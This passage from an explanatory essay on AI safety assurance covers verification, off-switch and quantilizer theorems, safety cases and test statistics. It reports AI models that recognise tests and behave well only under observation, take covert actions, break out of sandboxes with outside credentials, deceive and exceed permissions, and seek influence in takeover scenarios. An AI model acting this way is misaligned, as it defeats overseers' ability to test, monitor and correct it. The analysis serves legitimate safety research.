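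Biology is harder still, because proving that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone would require a model of what the sequence does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of about two billion atoms, chosen for its simplicity. A person has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Even a perfect model would need data about the particular body, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, which is over a million gigabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, likens asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

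Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weaker. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, so writing them down at least makes them explicit. Finally, they argue that if machines can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The second reply is convincing, but it shows only that the method is open about its assumptions, not that its guarantees are strong. The third is weaker, because a machine might have an accurate model that no person can read or audit, and an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out all of them.

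A more modest specification, such as that a synthesiser never makes a sequence on a given list, avoids much of the difficulty. This is a claim about text, whereas proving that the synthesiser never makes a harmless-looking sequence that hurts people would require a model of the body. Dalrymple and colleagues include provable limits of this sort among the easy early targets. A designer of new pathogens could get round the list, so the limit would stop only some attackers.

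A buyer would also have to know that her synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with no altered chip or hidden switch, and trust that no factory anywhere was selling machines that skip the check. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard, so their guarantee depends partly on diplomacy.

### What a proof of real software covers

The best-known proof that a working system is correct concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the computer. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical description of the kernel requires, for every input and every sequence of events.

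The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked as documented, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that about 600 lines of lower-level code were right. Later work removed the compiler assumption on some processors. The hardware remains a weak point for any such proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in the row beside it, even though the software's rules don't permit that change.

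The proof has still been useful. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a project by the American defence research agency DARPA that put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attack by hired experts.

If the bank ran its loan machine on the seL4 kernel, it could prove that the machine has no way to write to the customer records, whatever it tries. The proof would not show that the machine makes good loans. Because the kernel limits what a program can reach, the same proof holds for a calculator and for an intelligent agent. But the kernel protects the records only as long as nobody grants the machine access to them, and an employee who finds the restriction inconvenient may well grant it.

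Proof also takes a lot of work. Klein's team needed roughly 20 person-years for seL4, and Ammann says that the effort has historically scaled poorly as systems grow. Meanwhile, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 has, without human help, rewritten a toolkit for biologists. The toolkit has 16,000 lines of code, nearly twice as many as seL4, and the job might have taken a human engineer between two and 17 weeks.

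### What has come of the programme

Ammann's programme is the largest test so far of guaranteed safe AI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million, and David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could be useful in systems such as power grids while a verified "gatekeeper" checked what it did. Success might have persuaded governments that powerful AI should run only with a gatekeeper.

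The plan has since changed substantially. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a competition to build specialised AI for the work because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the projects already under way continued. One project team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

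Most of the new effort goes into tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together, and into cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects worth £22 million will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their subjects range from the code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. ARIA is also funding Galois, an American company, to develop a benchmark for how well AI reasons formally about code.

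Work on the verifier has gone well since 2024, but the plan to put a world model and a gatekeeper between powerful AI and the public has not. Ammann still lists open questions that the critics would recognise, including how anyone can trust that a proof is about the right system.

The change of direction also matters for competition. Dalrymple and colleagues thought that guaranteed systems could remain competitive. That seems plausible for a firewall, since customers will pay for one that nobody can break. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified tools, but argues that a developer who made them instead of generally capable AI would lose to others. A general assistant makes money by handling requests that nobody foresaw, so nobody has written specifications for them.

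### A machine that accepts being switched off

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, favours restricting what the machine tries to do. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one objective, whatever the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from her behaviour.

This can change the machine's attitude to its off switch. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal when it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine with a plan that is worth some amount $U$ to its owner. The machine doesn't know $U$ and has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and let the owner decide. An owner who knows $U$ and chooses rationally will allow the plan if $U$ is positive and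 press the switch if it is negative. On average, therefore, waiting is at least as good as anything the machine can do alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

Suppose the loan machine has a plan to call in some old debts. It estimates an 80% chance that the plan is worth £10,000 to the owner and a 20% chance that it will cost her £20,000, perhaps because she values those customers' goodwill. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × £10,000 − 0.2 × £20,000 = £4,000. If the machine waits, she will stop the plan in the bad case, so waiting is worth 0.8 × £10,000 = £8,000. The machine leaves the switch alone because waiting has the higher expected value.

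The machine must regard the switch as information. If it thinks of the owner's decision as random, like a lightning strike, waiting can never beat the better of its other two options. It must also think that she usually chooses well. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth £8,000 × (1 − $e$) − £4,000 × $e$, which exceeds £4,000 only if $e$ is below one third. As the machine becomes surer of its plan, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

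| The machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | £4,000 | 33% of the time |
| 99% | £9,700 | 2% of the time |
| 100% | £10,000 | Never better |

A machine is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and agree that it would be irresponsible to give her an off switch. But the machine relies on its own estimates of how good its plan is and how sound the person's judgment is. If it is confident but mistaken, it will overrule a sensible adult for the same reason it would overrule the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics, but this does not ensure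 that those statistics are accurate.

The theorem also assumes that the owner can tell whether the plan is good for her, which becomes less likely as machines devise plans that people struggle to follow. And it assumes that the machine already has her wishes as its objective, which nobody can yet prove about a model trained on examples. Even if someone could, the proof would guarantee only intent alignment, which wouldn't help the customers whose debts the bank calls in.

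### A machine that doesn't try too hard

Quantilizers offer some protection even if the objective is wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a baseline, which is a set of actions and how often a trusted source would take each one. The bank might use the lending plans that its clerks would write. The machine ranks these plans by its objective, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random, weighting each plan by how often the clerks would write it. With $q$ = 1%, it picks from the best 1% of the clerks' plans.

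Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the clerks choose plan $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the machine does. Discarding the other plans makes the remaining ones at most $1/q$ times as likely, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm that a plan causes, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

Expected harm is therefore at most the clerks' expected harm divided by $q$. Suppose one in a million of their plans would cause a banking crisis that costs £1 billion, and that the rest are harmless. The clerks' expected harm is £1,000 per plan, and the bound works out as follows:

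| $q$ | Highest possible chance of a crisis | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the machine copies the clerks) | 1 in 1,000,000 | £1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | £10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 |
| 0.0001% | Certain | £1 billion |

Restricted designs are attractive because nobody has to know which plans are dangerous, or why. In a quantilizer, the baseline limits how much the narrow spikes that worry Cross and colleagues can matter.

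As the last row of the table shows, the bound gives no protection once $q$ is as small as the share of disastrous plans. Small risks also add up. At $q$ = 1%, a bank that adopted a new plan every day for thirty years could face a 67% chance of a crisis, compared with about 1% if it left the work to its clerks.

Plans with several steps cause a further problem. Suppose a crisis would happen only after six unusual decisions in a row, each of which a clerk would make one time in ten. Clerks would make all six once in a million attempts, but a machine that quantilizes each decision separately at $q$ = 10% could make all six with certainty. To keep the bound, the machine has to rank and choose whole plans, which gets much harder as the plans get longer.

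The bank also needs a trustworthy baseline, and clerks can supply one only for work they can do. If the most profitable plan is beyond any clerk's ability, a quantilizer will almost never find it, but a rival's ordinary optimiser might. It is also unclear how to make a modern model behave like a quantilizer, and a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, describes training one as an open problem.

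### Which guarantee for which machine

The available grade of assurance depends mostly on how much of the machine, and of the world around it, somebody has been able to describe exactly:

| Kind of machine | Grade of assurance available in late 2026 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A small program written for proof, such as seL4 or a filter | Proof for every input | Faulty hardware, or a rule that permits harm |
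| A small neural network, such as the loan machine | Proof for stated ranges of inputs | Inputs outside those ranges, and consequences for borrowers |
| A controller in a well-understood physical setting | Proof or probability bound that is relative to a world model | Events that the model leaves out |
| A general-purpose model behind a proven filter | Proof that certain acts won't happen, and tests for everything else | Harm that the filter doesn't recognise |
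| A general-purpose model that acts freely in the world | Tests | Anything the tests missed |

Assistance games and quantilizers have no row in the table because their theorems apply only to machines that meet the stated conditions, and nobody can yet show that a large trained model does. A developer who wants a proof about such a model can get one by putting simpler machinery around it. She can then guarantee that the model won't do what the machinery blocks, but each permission she grants to make the model more useful reduces what the proof covers.

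## The view that evidence short of proof is enough

Regulators approve aircraft and medicines without proof that they are safe. They rely on evidence that the risk is small, and they expect manufacturers to correct faults found later. Many AI developers think society can accept general-purpose models on the same basis. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases models in stages and uses what goes wrong to improve the safeguards.

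Vaccines show how well relying on evidence short of proof can work. American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in 1998 after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. The trials missed that it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Doctors noticed the problem while it had harmed few children, and they could simply stop giving the vaccine, which they did within a year. Manufacturers then tested its successors in trials of more than 60,000 infants each.

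### How a safety case is built

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe increasingly offer a safety case, an argument that it is safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context. For example, a model might be safe enough to answer questions about mortgages but not to move money.

The developer starts with one claim, splits it into smaller claims, and gathers evidence for each. Suppose a bank wants a general-purpose model to run its lending, and has to argue that the model will almost never take customers' money without permission:

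| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries | Thousands of simulated tasks | Real tasks are different |
| A monitor catches most attempts | Staff plant fake attempts and count how many it catches | Real attempts are harder to spot |
| Staff can reverse a transfer that the monitor catches | Drills | The money moves on too quickly |

If the model tries once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses one attempt in 100, about ten attempts in a million tasks will succeed. But the model may try mainly when an attempt is hard to spot. If the monitor then misses half the attempts, about 500 will succeed. A safety case therefore needs evidence for each claim and for how the claims depend on each other. An unfinished case can still be useful. According to *Safety Cases Explained*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, sketching one helps researchers find gaps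 and hidden assumptions.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and to deploy. OpenAI addressed development in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page, these guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results.

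Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, developers should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they will block the model from going further, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site. They should keep records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter. Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. If nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

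OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement if the company followed them in full, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He also wants developers to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, since a bank would want to know that a clerk had tried to open the vault even if the lock had stopped him.

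OpenAI has since extended the approach beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During training, the company relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, because it can't yet be sure of the model's alignment. It also tests the sandboxes by having its strongest models try to break out. That is a sensible test, but a model could find a weakness and conceal it.

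Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
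3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card of test results with each model, and separate risk reports. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems, and in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It kept the "low" rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later.

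A rating like "low" is hard to check unless the developer has said what evidence would change it. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating for Anthropic's November models but complains that the company decides questions about risk thresholds on "vibes". His main example is whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's own research. The company was confident that its released model had not, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, for a somewhat different internal model. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic's research speed has doubled.

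### What a perfect test record is worth

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and that its failures are independent. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest rate she can't rule out is therefore

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

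The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model has no failures in 3,000 tests, the developer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but a rate near that limit would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. With one failure in 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

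Whether 1,000 failures matter depends on what they are. A bank could tolerate 1,000 badly worded letters, but perhaps not 1,000 emptied accounts. For a disaster that must never happen, testing alone can't practically provide enough evidence. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years.

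Aircraft engineers rely on much more than test flights. They know how metal fatigues, measure how often each part fails, and install backups for the important ones. They can then calculate the risk of a crash they have never seen. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a network with billions of adjustable numbers will fail. Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors often prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands. But an AI system, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it is being tested.

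The tests must also be independent. If a developer writes 3,000 prompts by rewording each of 100 situations 30 times, and the model treats all versions of a situation alike, she has in effect run only 100 tests. She then can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

The evaluators that grade a model's answers can share blind spots too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they were judging. Their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that Anthropic was more confident in some verdicts than its methods justified, but not that the model is unsafe.

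### When use is different from the tests

The calculation applies to real use only if real use resembles the tests. Suppose the bank's model always mishandles applicants who have recently been bankrupt. These applicants were one in 10,000 in the prosperous year from which the developer drew her tests, but they are one in 100 during a recession. The model has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, yet in the recession it will fail 1% of the time, ten times the rate the developer thought she had ruled out. More tests from the prosperous year would eventually expose the fault, but far fewer would be needed if they came from the recession.

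OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fault of this general kind, found that year in a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. Use by a few employees, before the public had the model, revealed failures that none of the existing tests had covered. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then let some employees use the model again.

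One remedy is to build the tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes a method in which researchers take real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed, keep the beginning of each, and have the new model continue it. These conversations are a much better sample of what people ask than prompts that researchers invent, but they can't include requests that people make only because the new model is more capable. For example, a bank that lets its model write letters this year may let it negotiate loans next year, and the old conversations would contain no negotiations.

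### When the model recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, however many times regulators ran it. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars were driven on the road.

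Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied the effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). To reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, they trained models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated environments that differed from the training. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

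Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that part of this large improvement came from the models' awareness of being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. In one training run, awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

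Researchers at Anthropic found something similar by changing the inside of a model. They looked for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's network that had become stronger during alignment training, and many were related to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The suppression may have damaged the model in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if awareness of being tested had been limiting its misbehaviour.

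The effect on the statistics is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for one. Only the tests it fails to recognise then provide any evidence about real use:

| Share of 3,000 tests that the model recognises | Tests that still count | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
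| 20.6% | 2,382 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | 0 | Any rate |

The tests a model recognises are probably not a random sample. If they were, recognising a fifth of them would hardly affect the result. But a scenario that offers a model an unguarded bank account may look contrived because of the temptation, so the model may recognise the tests that matter most. Developers also can't tell from the model's reasoning what share of the tests it recognised. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested without saying so.

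The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could only be solved by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic accepts makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The improvement may have come from much better behaviour or from a better ability to spot tests, and the sandbox figures can't show how much is due to each. Anthropic therefore also uses evidence from monitoring during training, transcripts of internal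 use, outside testers and studies of the network itself.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a model that misbehaves when it might be under observation has shown that it can misbehave, whether or not it noticed the test. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can detect faults and that a developer will sometimes act on them to its own disadvantage, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that pass.

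### Futures that fit the same tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in *"Interpretability" and "alignment" are fool's errands* (2024) that no amount of testing could settle whether a language model is aligned, even if the model never recognised a test. Suppose the bank's model has handled 3,000 applications well. Its record so far would be the same whether it will always handle them well or will start cheating people on 1 January 2030, on 2 January, or when it first receives an application from someone called Ursula. For any pattern of good behaviour, infinitely many others match it in every test and go wrong later.

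Arvan adapts a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Arvan thinks looking inside a network doesn't help, because it only gives researchers more observations, which also fit endlessly many patterns. He concludes that misalignment is far more probable whatever the evidence, because the misaligned patterns vastly outnumber the aligned ones.

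The usual reply is that this is true of all induction. Bread has nourished people so far, which also fits endlessly many theories on which it becomes poisonous next Tuesday, but that is no reason to avoid bread on Tuesday. The number of theories doesn't determine how probable they are. Arvan is right that tests can't distinguish between theories that predict the same results, so we have to judge those theories on other grounds. For example, we dismiss the theory about Tuesday because bread can't detect the date.

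A model that can recognise tests does have the means to behave differently in them. The difference shows up in a small calculation. Suppose a developer considers three possibilities and gives each a probability before she runs 3,000 tests:

| What the model is like | Probability before testing | Chance of passing every test | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always behaves well | 50% | 100% | 98% |
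| It fails 1% of the time, in tests and in use | 49% | Less than one in a trillion | Almost zero |
| It recognises every test, and behaves well only then | 1% | 100% | 2% |

The tests were very useful for ruling out the careless model, but ruling it out doubled the probability of the model that behaves well only in tests, to 2%. Another million tests of the same kind would not change that figure. If the developer had started with a probability of 20% for that model, she would have good reason to worry.

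Training may also encourage this behaviour. If developers punish misbehaviour only when they see it, they reward both a model that has become honest and one that has learned to misbehave only when they are not looking. Training might therefore plausibly produce the model in the last row, unlike Arvan's cheat of 2030, which is an arbitrary invention.

To tell the first model from the third, developers need evidence that would differ between the two. They can get it by making tests indistinguishable from real use, monitoring real use, examining the network, or checking what the training rewarded. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models cover most of these methods. None of this evidence would satisfy Arvan, who believes that people can at best hope to control misaligned models. A developer who agreed with him would still use many of the same monitors and sandboxes.

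### Correcting faults in time

The comparison with medicine also depends on being able to correct faults. OpenAI plans to reuse the model underneath GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the root cause of the problems and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If this succeeds, users may get an honest model soon. But rewarding the model for passing the tests that exposed the deception could teach it to hide the deception. To check for this, OpenAI would need new tests that it had kept out of training.

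AI systems may help developers correct faults faster. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, had mitigated ten alignment failures. This supports the developers' view, because one worry about iterative deployment is that faults will appear faster than people can fix them. But researchers, human or automated, can work only on failures that somebody has noticed, and mitigating a failure may not remove it. The developer must also test the repair, which again raises the problem of models that recognise tests.

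David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", and that these become intolerable as models grow more capable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his conclusion that "the time for trial and error is over". Robinson wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a catastrophe.

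Robinson accepts evidence short of proof, since nuclear plants and airports don't have proof of safety. He disagrees with OpenAI about how much evidence a developer needs before it takes a risk. The amount depends on the worst thing that could happen. Doctors could withdraw the RotaShield vaccine after it had harmed some children, but nobody could withdraw a model that had already escaped human control, so developers need the evidence about that risk before they take it.

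OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders had called for companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this evidence may be hardest to collect for the most capable models, where it is most needed.

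## The view that society can slip from human control even if each machine obeys

A safety case covers one model in one use. Several researchers argue that people could lose control of their economy, culture and government even if every model's safety case were sound. The argument took this form only in 2025. Two well-known earlier accounts, from 2019 and 2021, also describe a slow loss of control, but in both the loss depends on machines that don't quite do what their owners want.

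### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, tells two stories in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first doesn't require any machine to seek power. Machine learning is much better suited to tasks whose results can be measured quickly. For example, a machine can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying thousands of messages and keeping the ones that work. But it can't learn by trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure the result in time. Machine learning therefore gives the most help to people whose goals are easy to measure.

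Institutions already rely on proxies, and Christiano expects each proxy to come apart from its purpose as machines pursue it harder:

| Who uses the proxy | What they measure | What machines eventually deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulated customers, captured regulators and theft |
| Investors who want to change the world | Their impression of having an impact | Advisers who manipulate that impression |
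| Police | Complaints, and how safe people say they feel | Hidden failures and suppressed complaints |
| Legislators | Whether they seem to be solving problems | Voters who can no longer see the problems |

For a while, people would notice these abuses and fix the proxies. A city could, for example, forbid its police from discouraging complaints. But as the abuses became more sophisticated, people would need machines to find them, and those machines would also pursue something measurable, such as the number of abuses found.

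There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and educated people would disagree about whether the machines' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". In Langdon Winner's similar idea of reverse adaptation, managers stop caring about their original purpose. Christiano's citizens still care about theirs but can't tell whether anyone is serving it.

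Christiano wrote before chatbots that follow instructions in plain English existed. Bob can now ask one for the case against Alice and often get a good answer, which suggests that machine learning can help with some goals that are hard to measure. But developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Bob may rate an answer higher if it flatters him. The rating is therefore also a proxy, though it seems to be a better one than those in Christiano's examples.

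### Machines that seek influence

Christiano's second story does involve machines that seek power. Training tries out a vast number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence would also score well, because it would need a high score to be put into use. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. He worries because influence is useful for many different goals, whereas the goal the developer intended is a narrow target. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to scheme.

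Influence-seeking machines would at first make themselves useful. Giving more responsibility to machines that seem nice would only reward them for seeming nice, and automated detectors might start seeking influence too. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if much of it failed at once. The machines would then have less reason to behave, and a war or cyberattack could set off a chain of failures. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also describes a quieter version, in which an automated army ignores its generals' orders.

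The two stories can overlap, but they need different remedies. If developers could prove that every machine was intent-aligned, they would rule out the bang, because no machine would seek influence for itself, but only part of the whimper. For example, an aligned machine would tell a police chief who wants a safer city that hiding complaints won't help, but it would help a chief who wants a promotion hide them.

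Christiano presents both stories as what could happen if nobody solves intent alignment. He assumes the same when he argues that the change would be hard to reverse. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he compares AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. Once those employees do nearly everything, they can stop anyone who tries to take the work back, and they would want to. Employees who were aligned with humanity would presumably give the work back if people asked.

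### Production that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, focuses on the competition between machines rather than on the machines themselves. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that friend catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front.

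His main example of a dangerous process is the "production web":

1. Companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. Those that don't adopt it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else.
3. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell goods to the public very cheaply.
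4. Regulators can't follow the deals. Courts can't find any harm either, because competition law asks whether consumers are better off, and they are.
5. When people finally agree that the companies are not acting in their long-term interest, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them.
6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, and people die out.

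Critch then changes the details, but people lose control in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter ones relax theirs. A fast version takes little more than a year, with robots building 100,000 free houses a day and homeowners receiving cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. Critch explains the shared outcome by comparing competition to a control loop, like the one in a thermostat. If a company is slow to automate, a faster one takes its place.

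If Critch is right, aligning one company or shutting it down isn't enough. He recommends giving all the machines strong preferences against harming or sidelining people, and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He doesn't regard every such process as harmful, and he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

The variations make the idea vivid, but they are weak evidence that real competition is so robust, since Critch chose all the endings himself. The companies in his stories also have objectives that nobody can read, contained in networks trained to be productive. Shareholders with obedient machines, by contrast, could order them not to deplete the oxygen. They might still fail to do so if each owner hoped the others would hold back, as countries have often done over carbon emissions, but that would be a failure of cooperation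 among people who are still in control.

### Six claims

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors try to do without disobedient machines altogether. They published *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) in January 2025, and a shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), at a machine learning conference that July. The longer paper makes six claims:

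1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, broadly serve people at present, but nothing makes this automatic.
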